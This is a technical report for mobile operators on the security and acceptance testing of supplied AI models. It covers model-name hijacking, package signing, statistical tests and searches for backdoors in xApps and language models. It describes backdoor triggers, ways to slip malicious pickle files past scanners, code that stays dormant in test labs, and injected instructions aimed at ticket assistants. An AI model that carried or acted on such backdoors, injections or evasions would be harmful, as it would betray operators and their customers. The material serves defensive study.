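Public models often have no signature, and many scripts identify them by name alone. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker can exploit this on Hugging Face, where a model's name consists of its author's name and a title. If the author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name and upload a different model under the old title.

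The researchers looked for abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers. They registered one name from each catalogue and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their machines. When they deployed these models through the two cloud services, the code ran and gave them access to the environments hosting the models. Google's environment was a container with limited reach.

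The switch is harder to notice if the original author has moved its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so customers' scripts keep working. If the author then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the scripts download the attacker's model. An operator could run a ticket assistant for years using a name that has a new owner, because the change need not interrupt service.

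Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to reusable names, so an operator may be exposed through software it did not write.

One recommendation is to fix each download to a commit, an identifier that Hugging Face calculates from the contents of one version. If an attacker takes over the model's name, the old commit will not be there and the download should fail. A branch name such as "main" does not give this protection, because the owner can move it to a different version. Even with a fixed commit, the operator needs its own copy in case the original disappears, and should record the hash of every file in that copy.

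### Safer file formats and scanning

A fixed hash guarantees that the operator gets the same file every time, but this doesn't help if the file was malicious from the start. Pickle files carry this risk because they contain instructions that run when someone opens them. The safetensors format avoids it by holding only a short description of the weights followed by their values. An operator can refuse all pickle files, which CoSAI gives as an example of a deployment policy.

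Hugging Face repositories can contain code as well as weights, so a safe weights file offers little protection if the loading software runs a script stored next to it. A badly formed safetensors file could also exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

If a supplier offers only pickle, the operator can convert the file on an isolated machine, but converting it still requires opening it. The converted file also has a different hash, so the supplier's signature does not cover it and the operator has to sign it. Requiring the supplier to deliver a safe format is simpler.

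Scanners can list the functions a pickle file would call without running it, and flag the dangerous ones. A scanner that works from a list of known dangers will miss any function that isn't on it. An attacker can also corrupt a file near its end. Python still runs the instructions before the corrupted part, but a scanner may stop and report only that the file is damaged. The operator should therefore reject any file that a scanner cannot read to the end. Scanners of this kind cannot recognise harmful weights.

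### What 3GPP requires

Clause 4.2.3.3.5 of 3GPP's TS 33.117, a catalogue of security requirements for network products, requires a product to check a software package's integrity cryptographically when someone installs or upgrades it. The product must use a list of keys or certificates from authorised sources for this check, and it must not install a package that fails. The check also covers any model inside the package. A model file that arrives alone may not count as a software package, so the operator should settle with the vendor whether the requirement applies to it.

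When network data analytics functions (NWDAFs) from different vendors share models, 3GPP's Release 18 lets an NWDAF that trains models register a list of vendors whose NWDAFs may fetch them. The network uses this list to decide which requests to authorise. This controls who receives a model but does not prove to the recipient that the file is the one the vendor trained, so the operator still needs a signed hash.

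### Does O-RAN require signed packages?

The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists signing by the vendor and validation by the SMO as mandatory, and the specification that ETSI published in June 2025 confirms that signing is required. Riggio's article, published 13 months later, incorrectly says that current O-RAN specifications do not require signing, and concludes that operators cannot reliably verify a package when they receive it.

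| Rule for application packages | Strength |
|---|---|
| The supplier signs the package before delivery | Shall |
| The supplier signs each item in the package individually | Shall |
| The SMO verifies the package and its items on arrival | Shall |
| Each package is cryptographically bound to one operator before it enters the catalogue | Shall |
| Updates meet the same security requirements as packages | Shall |
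| Applications have protection against a return to older, possibly vulnerable versions | Should |

The text requires a signature on each item, but the accompanying procedure lets the supplier sign either a table of hashes or the complete package. Under either option, the supplier has to sign and the operator has to verify.

That text is version 9.01, and the alliance has revised it several times since. The alliance's mandatory list, published in February 2026, refers to version 14. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) announced version 15 in July, with stronger requirements for preventing unauthorised installation and for handling failed updates and rollbacks. Its summary mentions no change to the signing rule. A contract should name the latest version, which may be newer than version 15, because O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Statements and Announcements*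 has an 11 October entry for another 66 new or updated documents.

Riggio may still be right about some products, because a specification protects an operator only if the vendor follows it. The security certificate that the alliance introduced in July 2026 covers radio units, not the SMO. An operator can test its own SMO in an afternoon by submitting two packages that it should reject, one with a single altered byte and one with a different company's valid signature.

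The specifications require the operator to test packages for known vulnerabilities, but not to vet them deeply enough to find sophisticated malicious logic, which is much harder. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) warns that such logic can get through despite signature checks and a software bill of materials (SBOM). *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) found no concrete O-RAN mechanism for checking the integrity of applications once they are running.

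### A model delivered apart from its application

The signing rules in version 9.01 apply to application packages. If the steering model's weights are inside the xApp's package, the supplier must sign them and the SMO must verify them. The rules do not mention a weights file sent separately to an inference host.

Later versions have begun to cover models directly. Version 13 added security requirements for AI, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025*. Version 14 added checks on the other components a model depends on, according to the alliance's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025*. The alliance's mandatory list now includes "model integrity".

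That entry is too vague to rely on. A supplier could argue that an encrypted connection protects a model's integrity, but it protects the file only in transit, not on the disks at either end. The same part of the list includes adversarial training, differential privacy and model splitting. Few suppliers would apply all of these to every model, so the list reads more like a catalogue of possible controls than a set of duties. The alliance's summaries don't include a requirement for suppliers to sign a model file delivered on its own, so the operator should put that requirement in the contract and configure the inference host to refuse unsigned models.

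### What a valid signature cannot show

In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's network-management software, Orion, while it was being built. SolarWinds then signed the altered software with its own certificate and sent it to customers. Customers who compared every hash and verified the signature with the right key would have found nothing wrong.

The SolarWinds attackers did not need to steal the signing key, because the company's normal release process signed their code. CoSAI nevertheless cites the case as an example of leaked signing keys. Short-lived certificates would not have stopped the attack, and a transparency log would have shown a signature that SolarWinds meant to make. Signing also does not protect against honest mistakes, such as the unit error in the steering model's free capacity.

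A provenance record can help if it comes from a machine the attacker does not control. In the SolarWinds attack, malware replaced a source file during the build, so a record written by the build machine could have listed the clean source code and still looked correct. If a separate system observes the build and signs the record, the attacker has to break into both that system and the build machine.

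Reproducible builds provide stronger evidence. Two parties independently build the software from the same source code with the same tools, and the results should match bit for bit. A clean rebuild of Orion would have differed from the file SolarWinds shipped. A supplier can offer this check for the xApp's code, and an independent auditor can do the rebuild if the source code is confidential.

Suppliers can seldom repeat a training run and get an identical model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Processors that share the work of training may add numbers in a different order on each run. Each tiny difference affects the next step, and training can take millions of steps. Random starting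 weights, different hardware and newer software libraries can also change the result.

A supplier can remove much of this variation by using the same random numbers, order of calculation and equipment each time. This is realistic for a model as small as the steering example. For a large language model, it could mean reserving the same type of machines and paying for the whole training run again, and an outsider would also need the training data.

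Some steps after training, such as converting the weights to another format or packaging them with the xApp, are easier to repeat exactly than training itself. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training finishes and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. If the supplier keeps the signed original, an auditor can repeat the later steps and check whether they produce the file the operator received.

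To check the training itself, the supplier can retrain the model and confirm that the new copy behaves much like the old one. This would expose a large change to the weights after training, but it would easily miss a backdoor like the one on the Colosseum testbed unless the comparison happened to include the trigger.

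## Testing a new model before it goes live

Once the operator has verified the files, it knows that it has the version 2.3 the supplier released, but not how that version will treat phones. The operator can't read this from the weights, so it has to give the model inputs and examine the outputs. The procedure below needs only a test copy or a preview address, so it works on a model that the operator cannot inspect.

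### Limits fixed before the test

The operator first lists what the model may do. A steering model, for example, may choose a cell from the list of candidates or leave the phone where it is. The operator then sets hard limits, and a model that breaks any of them even once fails the test. One limit could be that the model never moves a phone to a cell with a signal below 0.20.

Version 2.3 breaks this rule. Its new weights, 0.55 for signal and 0.45 for free capacity, keep the phone in the earlier farming example on the nearby cell. But if the nearby cell has a signal of 0.6 and free capacity of 0.3, it scores 0.465. A distant cell with a signal of 0.15 and free capacity of 0.95 scores 0.51, so the phone is sent there instead. The new weights make the fault rarer but don't remove it, and an operator that retested only the original example would have missed this.

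The operator can ask for another release, or it can make the xApp discard cells below 0.20 before the model scores them. A rule outside the model still applies if a later release is faulty or compromised. If the operator adds the rule, it should test the rule and the model together, because it will run them together.

### Test data the supplier has never seen

If the supplier measured the rural improvement reported in its notice on the same 120 cells it added to the training data, the result is weak evidence of how the model will perform on other cells. The operator should test on different rural cells, and on weeks after the training data end, because a cell's data change little from one week to the next.

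A supplier may already hold more of the operator's data than the test team realises, for example from past support cases. The operator can set aside some cells for testing and keep their records on its own systems. If the supplier hosts the model, however, it receives those records when the operator runs the test, so the operator needs a fresh sample for each release or a contract term that forbids training on test inputs.

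### Both versions on the same inputs

The operator next runs versions 2.2 and 2.3 on the same records and compares their outputs one by one. For a model that predicts equipment failures, the records usually show which version was right. A model that steers phones between cells is harder to check, because the records show only how each phone fared in the cell that version 2.2 chose for it. If version 2.3 would have chosen another cell, the operator can't tell whether the call would have dropped there.

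Replaying records is still useful because it shows where the two versions disagree. If they agree on 96% of a million recorded decisions, the operator can concentrate on the other 40,000. Engineers can read a sample of them, and a simulator can estimate how those calls would have gone under the new version.

The operator can run both versions of the model in a simulator with the same phones, movements and radio conditions, and record which calls each version drops. In this paired comparison, calls that both versions drop or both keep cancel out, so the result depends only on the calls where the versions differ.

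### Showing that the new version is not much worse

Testers often look for a statistically significant difference between the old and new versions and approve the new one if they find none. This makes small tests easier to pass, because a test of 50 calls will rarely find a significant difference. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the new version is worse by no more than a stated margin.

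Let n be the number of simulated calls, b the number that only the new version dropped, and c the number that only the old version dropped. The increase in the drop rate is (b − c) / n. With 95% confidence, the true increase is below:

(b − c) / n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The new version passes if this upper bound is below the margin. The table shows invented results for 10,000 simulated calls in each type of cell, with a margin of 0.10 percentage points. The drop rates match those in the supplier's notice.

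| Cells | Dropped by both | Only by 2.2 | Only by 2.3 | Increase (points) | Upper bound (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 45 | 45 | 15 | −0.30 | −0.17 | Pass |
| City | 30 | 10 | 11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | Pass |
| Stadiums and stations | 50 | 20 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.38 | Fail |

The city cells passed only because the operator paired the calls. If it had tested each version on a separate set of 10,000 calls and found the same drop rates, the upper bound would have been about 0.16 points, and the city cells would have failed. They would also have failed in a test of 1,000 paired calls in which each version dropped one call that the other completed. The upper bound would then have been 0.23 points, even though the versions performed equally well.

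The formula assumes that calls are independent, but a jammed cell in a crowded stadium may drop hundreds at once, so 10,000 calls from one match amount to far fewer than 10,000 separate tests. It is safer to simulate many matches and calculate the upper bound from the difference in drop rate for each match. If 20 matches give an average increase of 0.02 points with a standard deviation of 0.15, the upper bound is about 0.08 points.

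The operator has to judge how large a margin is acceptable for its customers, because statistics can't determine that. In a region with a million calls a day, a margin of 0.10 percentage points accepts up to 1,000 more dropped calls a day. Small losses can also accumulate over several releases. Ten updates that each raised the drop rate by 0.08 percentage points could all pass a large enough test and together add 0.8 points. The operator can prevent this by also comparing every release with one fixed older version.

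### Groups, emergency calls and rare events

An average over the whole network can improve while some cells get much worse, so the operator needs separate results by cell type, load, region, phone model and type of customer. Combining three cell types, three load levels, eight regions and four classes of phone makes 288 groups even before customers are divided by type, and many of those groups have too few calls to test.

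Requiring a pass in every group protects customers but can reject good updates. If an acceptable model has a 90% chance of passing in each of 20 independent groups, it has only a 12% chance of passing all of them. The operator can fix this by testing each group on more data. If that raises the chance to 99.5% per group, the model has about a 90% chance of passing all 20. The operator can reserve the formal test for perhaps 20 groups and check the rest only for large drops in performance.

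Emergency calls need their own test because they can fail while ordinary calls go through, as happened at Optus. Most records contain too few emergency calls to give a useful drop rate, so the operator has to generate them in a laboratory, with old and new phones and with some cells switched off. At the 1% failure rate of the Telstra outage, 300 test calls would have had a 95% chance of including at least one failure, if the failures were evenly spread.

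The operator can test the model on events that happen once a year or less, such as a cup final, midnight on New Year's Eve or a storm that cuts power to a third of the cells. It can replay the measurements recorded during these events in their original order, then make them harsher, for example by doubling the load. It can also feed the model missing values, negative throughput and a clock set to 2006. One storm provides too little data for statistics, so engineers should review the model's decisions and judge whether they are sensible.

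### Laboratories and digital twins

A laboratory network uses a few real base stations and phones. It is useful for finding mismatched units and model outputs that arrive too late for a control loop of one second or less. The operator should also install its other applications there and run them long enough for slow cycles to appear, such as the one described earlier between the energy-saving rApp and the steering xApp.

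Malicious code can stay inactive if it detects that it is running in a laboratory, so the operator should give the test cells realistic names. The code in Riggio's hypothetical case waited for a set period after installation, so the operator should also move the laboratory clock forward by several months. The operator needs to search separately for triggers deliberately hidden in the model's weights.

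A network digital twin is a software copy of a particular network, which the operator builds from its maps, settings and traffic records. It can cover thousands of cells and, unlike a replay of old records, it calculates what happens after a phone moves. Its accuracy depends on how closely it matches the real network. Before testing version 2.3, the operator should run version 2.2 in the twin and compare the results with live measurements. If 0.70% of calls at stadiums drop in the real network but only 0.40% drop in the twin, the twin is missing something that causes drops there.

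A twin that reproduces version 2.2 perfectly may still be wrong about version 2.3. The new version keeps phones on nearly full cells, which the old version tended to avoid, so the operator has few live measurements of such cells to check the twin against. This is one reason to follow the simulation with a limited live trial.

### Recording the decision

The operator records the hashes of the model and the test data, the limits and the date it set them, the result for each group, and the name of the person who decided whether the model goes live. It should set the limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, someone who wants the rural improvement can argue that the 0.10-point limit was always too strict for stadiums.

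Given the results above, the operator could approve version 2.3 for rural and city cells, with the minimum-signal rule in place. It could keep version 2.2 in stadiums and stations if the product can run both versions. If a manager overrides a failed test, the record should include the reason.

A supplier may resubmit a rejected model with new weights. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten equally bad versions passes is about 40%. The supplier can also adjust the weights to suit a test it has seen. The operator should therefore limit the number of attempts and use new test data for each one.

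### What 3,000 clean tests cannot show

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 / n on the failure rate. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 0.1%.

Ericsson's optimisation AI produces roughly 100 million outputs a day. At that volume, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 failures a day. The tests cannot rule out this rate, but they don't show that the model fails this often.

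Tests before deployment reveal little about a rare trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger, the chance of it appearing at least once in 3,000 tests is 1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The operator would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of including it, and would also have to notice the strange answer. Yet at 100 million inputs a day, the live model would receive the trigger about 100 times daily.

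These figures assume that test inputs arise in the same way as live ones. An attacker can choose as the trigger a combination of measurements that never occurs naturally, and then send it, as in the Colosseum experiment. Random testing would never find that trigger. Ordinary acceptance tests are therefore a poor defence against deliberate backdoors, although they work well against common faults.

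### What the published schemes test

3GPP's TS 28.105 (ETSI version, October 2025) covers testing models and emulating their use. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025) and the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), run by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, cover security. The O-RAN ALLIANCE publishes an end-to-end test specification for complete radio networks.

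| Scheme | What it examines | Does it test how a model behaves? |
|---|---|---|
| TS 28.105, model testing | Outputs on test data | Yes |
| TS 28.105, emulation | The model in an imitation of the network | Yes |
| Network digital twin | The model's effect on a simulated copy of the network | Yes, if the twin is accurate |
| O-RAN end-to-end tests | A complete radio network as a black box | Indirectly |
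| O-RAN security tests | Encryption, logins, signatures, known flaws | No |
| NESAS and O-RAN assurance | Security of the product and, in NESAS, the vendor's development process | No |

Under TS 28.105, the operator's management system can have a testing function run a model on test data. A successful test returns the model's output for every example, which the operator needs for a paired comparison. The specification lists measures including accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that were correct), recall (the share of real cases caught) and several kinds of average error. These are better suited to a model that predicts faults than to one that steers phones, for which the operator cares about dropped calls.

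The specification allows the function that trained a model to test it as well, so a supplier can test its own model. The testing requirements do not include a way for operators to supply their own test data, so operators should secure that right in the contract. The requirements do provide for testing several models as a group, but the training function creates the group, so an energy-saving rApp and a steering xApp from rival suppliers would probably not be tested together.

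The specification uses "shall" for the basic testing features and "should" for choosing measures and for emulation. It describes what the management system can do but sets no pass mark. It also lets the system load a new model without a specific request from the operator. The operator can set a policy for this in advance, such as a minimum test score or permitted hours, but if it leaves the policy empty, it may have given up its approval step.

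Models that keep learning on the live network through reinforcement learning may have no separate testing or emulation step, according to ETSI's specification, though the current release does not support this kind of learning. For any reinforcement learning, the specification calls for limits on the settings the model may try, and for fallbacks such as switching to a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning.

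The O-RAN security tests include a chapter called "ML security validation", which lists traffic steering as one use of AI. In the June 2025 version, the chapter's only test is for data poisoning, and its entire text is the word "Void". The O-RAN ALLIANCE published version 13 in July 2026. The summary of that version describes new tests for encrypted links, certificates and the connection to radio units, but none for models.

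ETSI's signature test checks that a properly signed package passes verification, with a screenshot as evidence. It doesn't include an altered package that should fail, so a system that accepts every package could pass.

NESAS combines an audit of how a vendor develops and maintains its products with laboratory tests of those products. The O-RAN ALLIANCE set up an assurance programme with GSMA in 2025 and planned specifications for the radio unit, the distributed unit (the part of a base station that handles fast radio processing) and the SMO. The first specification, for the radio unit, came out in July 2026, and the alliance designed it for reuse under NESAS. An assured SMO would be useful because the SMO verifies and installs xApps, but it will still install a badly trained steering model.

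The end-to-end specification may be more useful for model updates than its purpose suggests, because an operator could run the same tests with version 2.2 of the model installed and then with version 2.3. The tests include handovers and heavy signalling load. Version 10 of the specification extended the load test from one cell to several and added a high-speed train scenario.

General guidance on testing machine learning exists. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* describes TR 103 910, a technical report that offers measures of correctness, robustness, bias and security and recommends testing according to risk. For telecoms, however, *2026.02 IORS* (2026), from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, summarises a presentation arguing that 3GPP, ETSI, the O-RAN ALLIANCE and others still need to develop frameworks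 for validating and testing AI.

### Supplier reports and independent reports

Operators have published little about their acceptance tests. Brief statements that testing or a trial took place, like those about AT&T and Swisscom, lack the detail another operator would need to copy the method or judge the results.

The operator should still use the supplier's report, mainly to decide what to test, because the supplier knows the model's weak points. In the notice for version 2.3, for example, the supplier disclosed that performance at stadiums gets worse. Admissions of weakness deserve more trust than claims of success, since the supplier has little reason to invent weaknesses.

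The supplier's tests may also contain the same mistakes as its product, as CrowdStrike's did. An outside laboratory that runs the supplier's test cases on the supplier's data would repeat those mistakes, so independent data matter at least as much as an independent tester. The operator can check the report itself with little effort by rerunning 200 of the supplier's cases and comparing the outputs.

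### Language-model assistants

A ticket assistant's text is harder to score than a choice of cell. Public benchmarks help an operator choose between models. GSMA launched its Open-Telco benchmarks in 2025. At the time, GPT-4 scored below 75% on TeleQnA, which tests telecom knowledge, and below 40% on sorting 3GPP documents. GSMA introduced a second version that October (GSMA, 2025).

The scores are too imprecise to justify approving an update. The *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* gives a standard error for each score. The ranges below are based on the January 2026 scores and standard errors for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

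| Benchmark | Questions | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA (telecom knowledge) | 1,000 | 78.3% | 76–81% |
| TeleLogs (finding causes of faults) | 100 | 38% | 28–48% |
| TeleMath (telecom calculations) | 100 | 31% | 22–40% |
| 3GPP document sorting | 100 | 25% | 16–34% |

If an update raised a model's published TeleLogs score from 38% to 50%, the increase would not be convincing evidence of improvement, because two scores this imprecise must differ by about 13 or 14 points. An operator that ran both versions itself could detect a smaller change by comparing their answers question by question.

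GSMA argues that general-purpose models remain weak in telecoms. Its Naresh Chouhan warned in September that the leading models had improved but still did not perform well in the sector (Pearce, 2026, *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge*). In *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*, Louis Powell of GSMA reports that the top three models on GSMA's leaderboard are all adapted to telecoms. AT&T's OTel 2.0, built on Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, came first.

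GSMA runs the leaderboard and also supplied OTel 2.0's initial training data, about 15 billion tokens (word fragments) from documents by 3GPP, ETSI and other standards bodies. Some benchmarks test knowledge of the same standards. Powell describes no check for overlap between the training data and the test questions, so part of the lead may reflect familiarity with the source material.

The benchmarks are moving closer to operational work. The second version added network management, configuration and troubleshooting, according to Powell. *Soluzioni AI per le telco, GSMA lancia due sfide globali* (Maci, 2026) reported two new GSMA competitions, one of them for AI agents that optimise radio networks. But no public benchmark contains this operator's tickets, products and team names. The operator can build its own test from 1,000 closed tickets, using the team that solved each problem as the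 correct answer, because the ticket may first have gone to the wrong team.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the operator should run every ticket several times. Repeated runs can distinguish between two assistants that are both right 95% of the time. An assistant that always fails on the same 5% of tickets will get the other 95% right in all of ten runs, and staff can learn which tickets to take over. An assistant with a 5% chance of failing on any ticket will get only about 60% of tickets right in all ten runs. The test also needs many different tickets, because ten runs of 300 tickets are not 3,000 independent tests. If no run fails, the upper bound on the share of tickets that the assistant cannot handle is nearer 1% than 0.1%.

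An assistant that can use tools, such as a ticketing or ordering system, needs testing on its actions as well as its replies. The operator connects it to simulated tools that record each request, then checks the final state of the records. The assistant may say it has reported a fault in cell A without opening a ticket, and a reviewer who read only the reply would mark it correct.

The imitation tools should sometimes fail. For example, if the ordering system accepts an order for a new modem but never sends confirmation, a careless assistant will order a second one. Some test complaints should also contain hostile instructions, such as a line telling the assistant to credit the customer's account. The hard limits still apply during testing. If the assistant has no authority to restart a base station, a single attempt to do so is enough to reject the update, even if the imitation tool refused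 the request.

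## Searching a supplied model for hidden triggers

Ordinary acceptance tests will probably miss a backdoor whose trigger is rare, so an operator has to search for one deliberately. The methods it can use depend on how much of the model the supplier hands over.

### What the operator can see

| Access | What the operator can try | Where this is common |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Look for poisoned examples, retrain the model, and use every method below | Models trained in-house, a few public models |
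| Weights only | Reconstruct triggers, examine the model's internal calculations, remove suspicious parts | Public models, xApps with a readable model file |
| Inputs and outputs only | Filter the inputs, compare the outputs with another model's | Hosted models, sealed xApps |

An operator that has the training data can run every example through the model and compare the activations, the numbers the model calculates between its input and its output. Poisoned examples often form a separate cluster because the model processes the trigger differently from everything else. Suppliers seldom release training data, but an independent auditor could run this search under the audit terms described earlier.

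An operator may be unable to read a model's weights even when the model runs on its own machines, because the supplier may have compiled or encrypted the steering model inside the xApp. An operator that wants to search the weights should ask for a contract that gives it a readable copy or lets an auditor read one.

### Earlier methods and how they have fared

Trigger reconstruction starts with a harmful output and searches for an input change that would cause it. For a steering model, a program would look for the smallest change to the measurements that makes the model choose cell A in all conditions. If cell A needs only a tiny change and every other cell needs a large one, the model may contain a backdoor. The search is harder for language models because a program has to replace whole words, whereas it can adjust measurements by small amounts.

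Activation analysis looks for inputs that produce unusual activations, which are the values calculated by the model's neurons. Pruning removes the neurons that stay idle on clean inputs, because the backdoor may depend on them.

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, tested such methods for several years in a programme called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it needed a lot of computing. Statistical analysis of the weights was much faster and worked best on small models when the defender had other models for reference. It might suit xApps, which are usually small, but methods developed for one kind of AI often failed on another.

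Many detectors were trained on backdoors that almost always work. Four of them had perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Detectors in a question-answering test, however, lost little accuracy on unreliable backdoors. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger 50 times.

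The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by accident and that an attacker could exploit. For example, an image model might associate cows with grass. A detector that flags a steering model may therefore have found a shortcut learned from a quirk in the supplier's city data, so the alarm alone is not evidence of sabotage. The operator should still fix the shortcut.

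Activation analysis has produced high scores, but usually with help that an operator would not have. In TrojAI, simple classifiers trained on activations averaged 0.935 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but their training examples contained the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but switching off the features that detected a trigger did not always disable the backdoor.

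Searches that start without the trigger have had less success on language models. The best method in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reliably recovered triggers in toy settings, but none of the paper's methods worked in realistic ones. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared its own reconstruction method with several older ones. The older methods found the one-token trigger "mb" only in some combinations of model and dataset, and they trailed the new method by a wider margin on the phrase "Tell me seriously."

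Removing a backdoor is also unreliable. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off a backdoor, so an operator that blocks only one known phrase is poorly protected.

*Backdoor Collapse* describes a more promising method that does not require knowing the trigger. The defender adds new backdoors, which draw the unknown one towards them inside the model, and then retrains the model to give harmless answers. This cut the average success rate of attacks to 4.41%. If every attempt had that chance, an attacker would still have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 16 tries. Retraining also changes the weights, so the supplier's signature and test results would no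 longer apply to the operator's model.

### ORAN-DEFEND: filtering the measurements

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for xApps that the operator cannot read or retrain. The filter sits between the network's measurements and the xApp, and is meant to remove the trigger before the measurements reach the model.

The operator first runs the xApp in a trusted test cell and records clean windows of KPIs (network measurements). Each window contains eight measurements over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. Six are the data rate, error rate and coding scheme in each direction, and the other two are the strength and quality of the signal from the base station. The filter rescales them all to have the same average and spread.

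These numbers don't vary independently. When a signal weakens, for example, the data rate usually falls and errors rise. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the clean windows vary, and Uddin and colleagues kept 20 of them. The filter then replaces each live window s with its projection ŝ, the part that lies along those directions:

ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)

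Here μ is the average clean window, U is a table with the 20 directions as its columns, and Uᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The xApp receives ŝ instead of s. The size of what the filter threw away is the residual:

ρ = ‖s − ŝ‖

This is the ordinary distance between the two windows, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The filter raises an alert if ρ is larger than it was for 99% of the clean windows.

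A simple example of the calculation uses two measurements, data rate and signal quality, both scaled to average zero. Clean windows vary along a single direction, (0.8, 0.6), because the two measurements rise and fall together. A window's projection is (0.8, 0.6) multiplied by the sum of 0.8 times its data rate and 0.6 times its signal quality. The alert threshold is 0.3.

| Window | Measurements | What the xApp receives | Residual | Alert |
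|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1.6, 1.2) | (1.6, 1.2) | 0 | No |
| Trigger: lower rate, higher quality | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.6, 1.2) | 1 | Yes |
| Trigger: both lower | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0 | No |

The trigger in the middle row is a combination that does not occur naturally. The filter detects it and restores the original measurements exactly. The trigger in the bottom row looks like ordinary bad reception and lies along the normal direction, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

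The 99% threshold also means that about 1% of clean windows will raise an alert. With one window a second, a single stream of measurements would produce about 864 false alerts a day, so staff would need some other check before acting on an alert.

### What the ORAN-DEFEND tests found

Uddin and colleagues used 16,482 windows recorded on Colosseum, the testbed where Lacava and colleagues ran their poisoned xApp. The xApp Uddin's team built was much simpler, choosing between one action that maintained service and one that harmed it. They poisoned it with four families of attack, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, the methods from the earlier experiment. The other two were BadRL, which poisons only the moments when a changed decision matters most, and Q-Incept, which adds fabricated experiences to the stored training data.

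In the table, recovery is the share of the lost reward that a defence restored. The autoencoder is an alternative filter.

| Attack | Recovery, trigger outside the normal directions | Share of the overlapping trigger's length outside them | Recovery, overlapping trigger | Recovery with autoencoder, overlapping trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 100% | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
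| Q-Incept | 100% | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 100% | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The main result is the full recovery in the second column, but the researchers' test design almost guarantees it. They took a change to the measurements, removed the part along the normal directions, and used the rest as the trigger, which is exactly what the filter removes. The test does confirm that the xApp still works on filtered measurements, but it gives no reason to expect attackers to choose such a trigger, and an attacker who knew about the filter would avoid one.

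Uddin and colleagues stated this condition and also tested the unedited change, which lowered data rates and raised error rates as bad reception would. In that test, the filter failed almost completely against two families and mostly failed against SleeperNets. (Another table in the paper lists 7.5% for SleeperNets instead of 22.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The residual distinguished triggered windows from clean ones little better than guessing, and in some cases the triggered windows looked more normal than the clean ones.

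The paper concludes that only the share of the trigger outside the normal directions predicts recovery. Recovery does rise with that share across the four results, but four is a small sample, and the attacks also differ in other ways.

The autoencoder did much better. It is a small neural network that learns to compress a clean window into 24 numbers and rebuild it. Unlike the projection, it can learn curved relationships, such as a data rate that stops rising once the signal is good enough. It trains on clean windows alone, so an operator could build one without having seen an attack. But the rebuilt windows lost roughly an eighth of the ordinary variation, with an average squared error of 0.124 on measurements whose normal variance was 1. A steering model might need some of that variation, so the operator should test the model and the filter together.

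Uddin and colleagues also report a classifier that separated clean from triggered windows perfectly for all four attacks in cross-validation, where they trained it on some episodes and tested it on others. The classifier learned from windows labelled clean or triggered, so it needed examples of the attack. An operator facing an unknown trigger has no such examples, and the test does not show whether a classifier trained on one attack would recognise another.

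The recordings used to train the filter must not contain triggers. When 10% of the recorded windows contained the overlapping trigger, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the filter had learned to treat the trigger as normal. An operator should therefore record in a controlled test cell, and include busy hours and bad weather so that the filter doesn't remove real conditions that were missing from the recordings. Nobody has yet reported running ORAN-DEFEND on a live controller, which Uddin and colleagues leave to future work.

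### When the trigger is an ordinary condition

Suppose the attacker chooses high load as the trigger, so that the steering model sends phones to the wrong cell whenever cell A is more than 90% full. No filter can remove this trigger without also removing the real load data, and the model is useless without that data. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with any measurements, because the evening rush will set off the backdoor.

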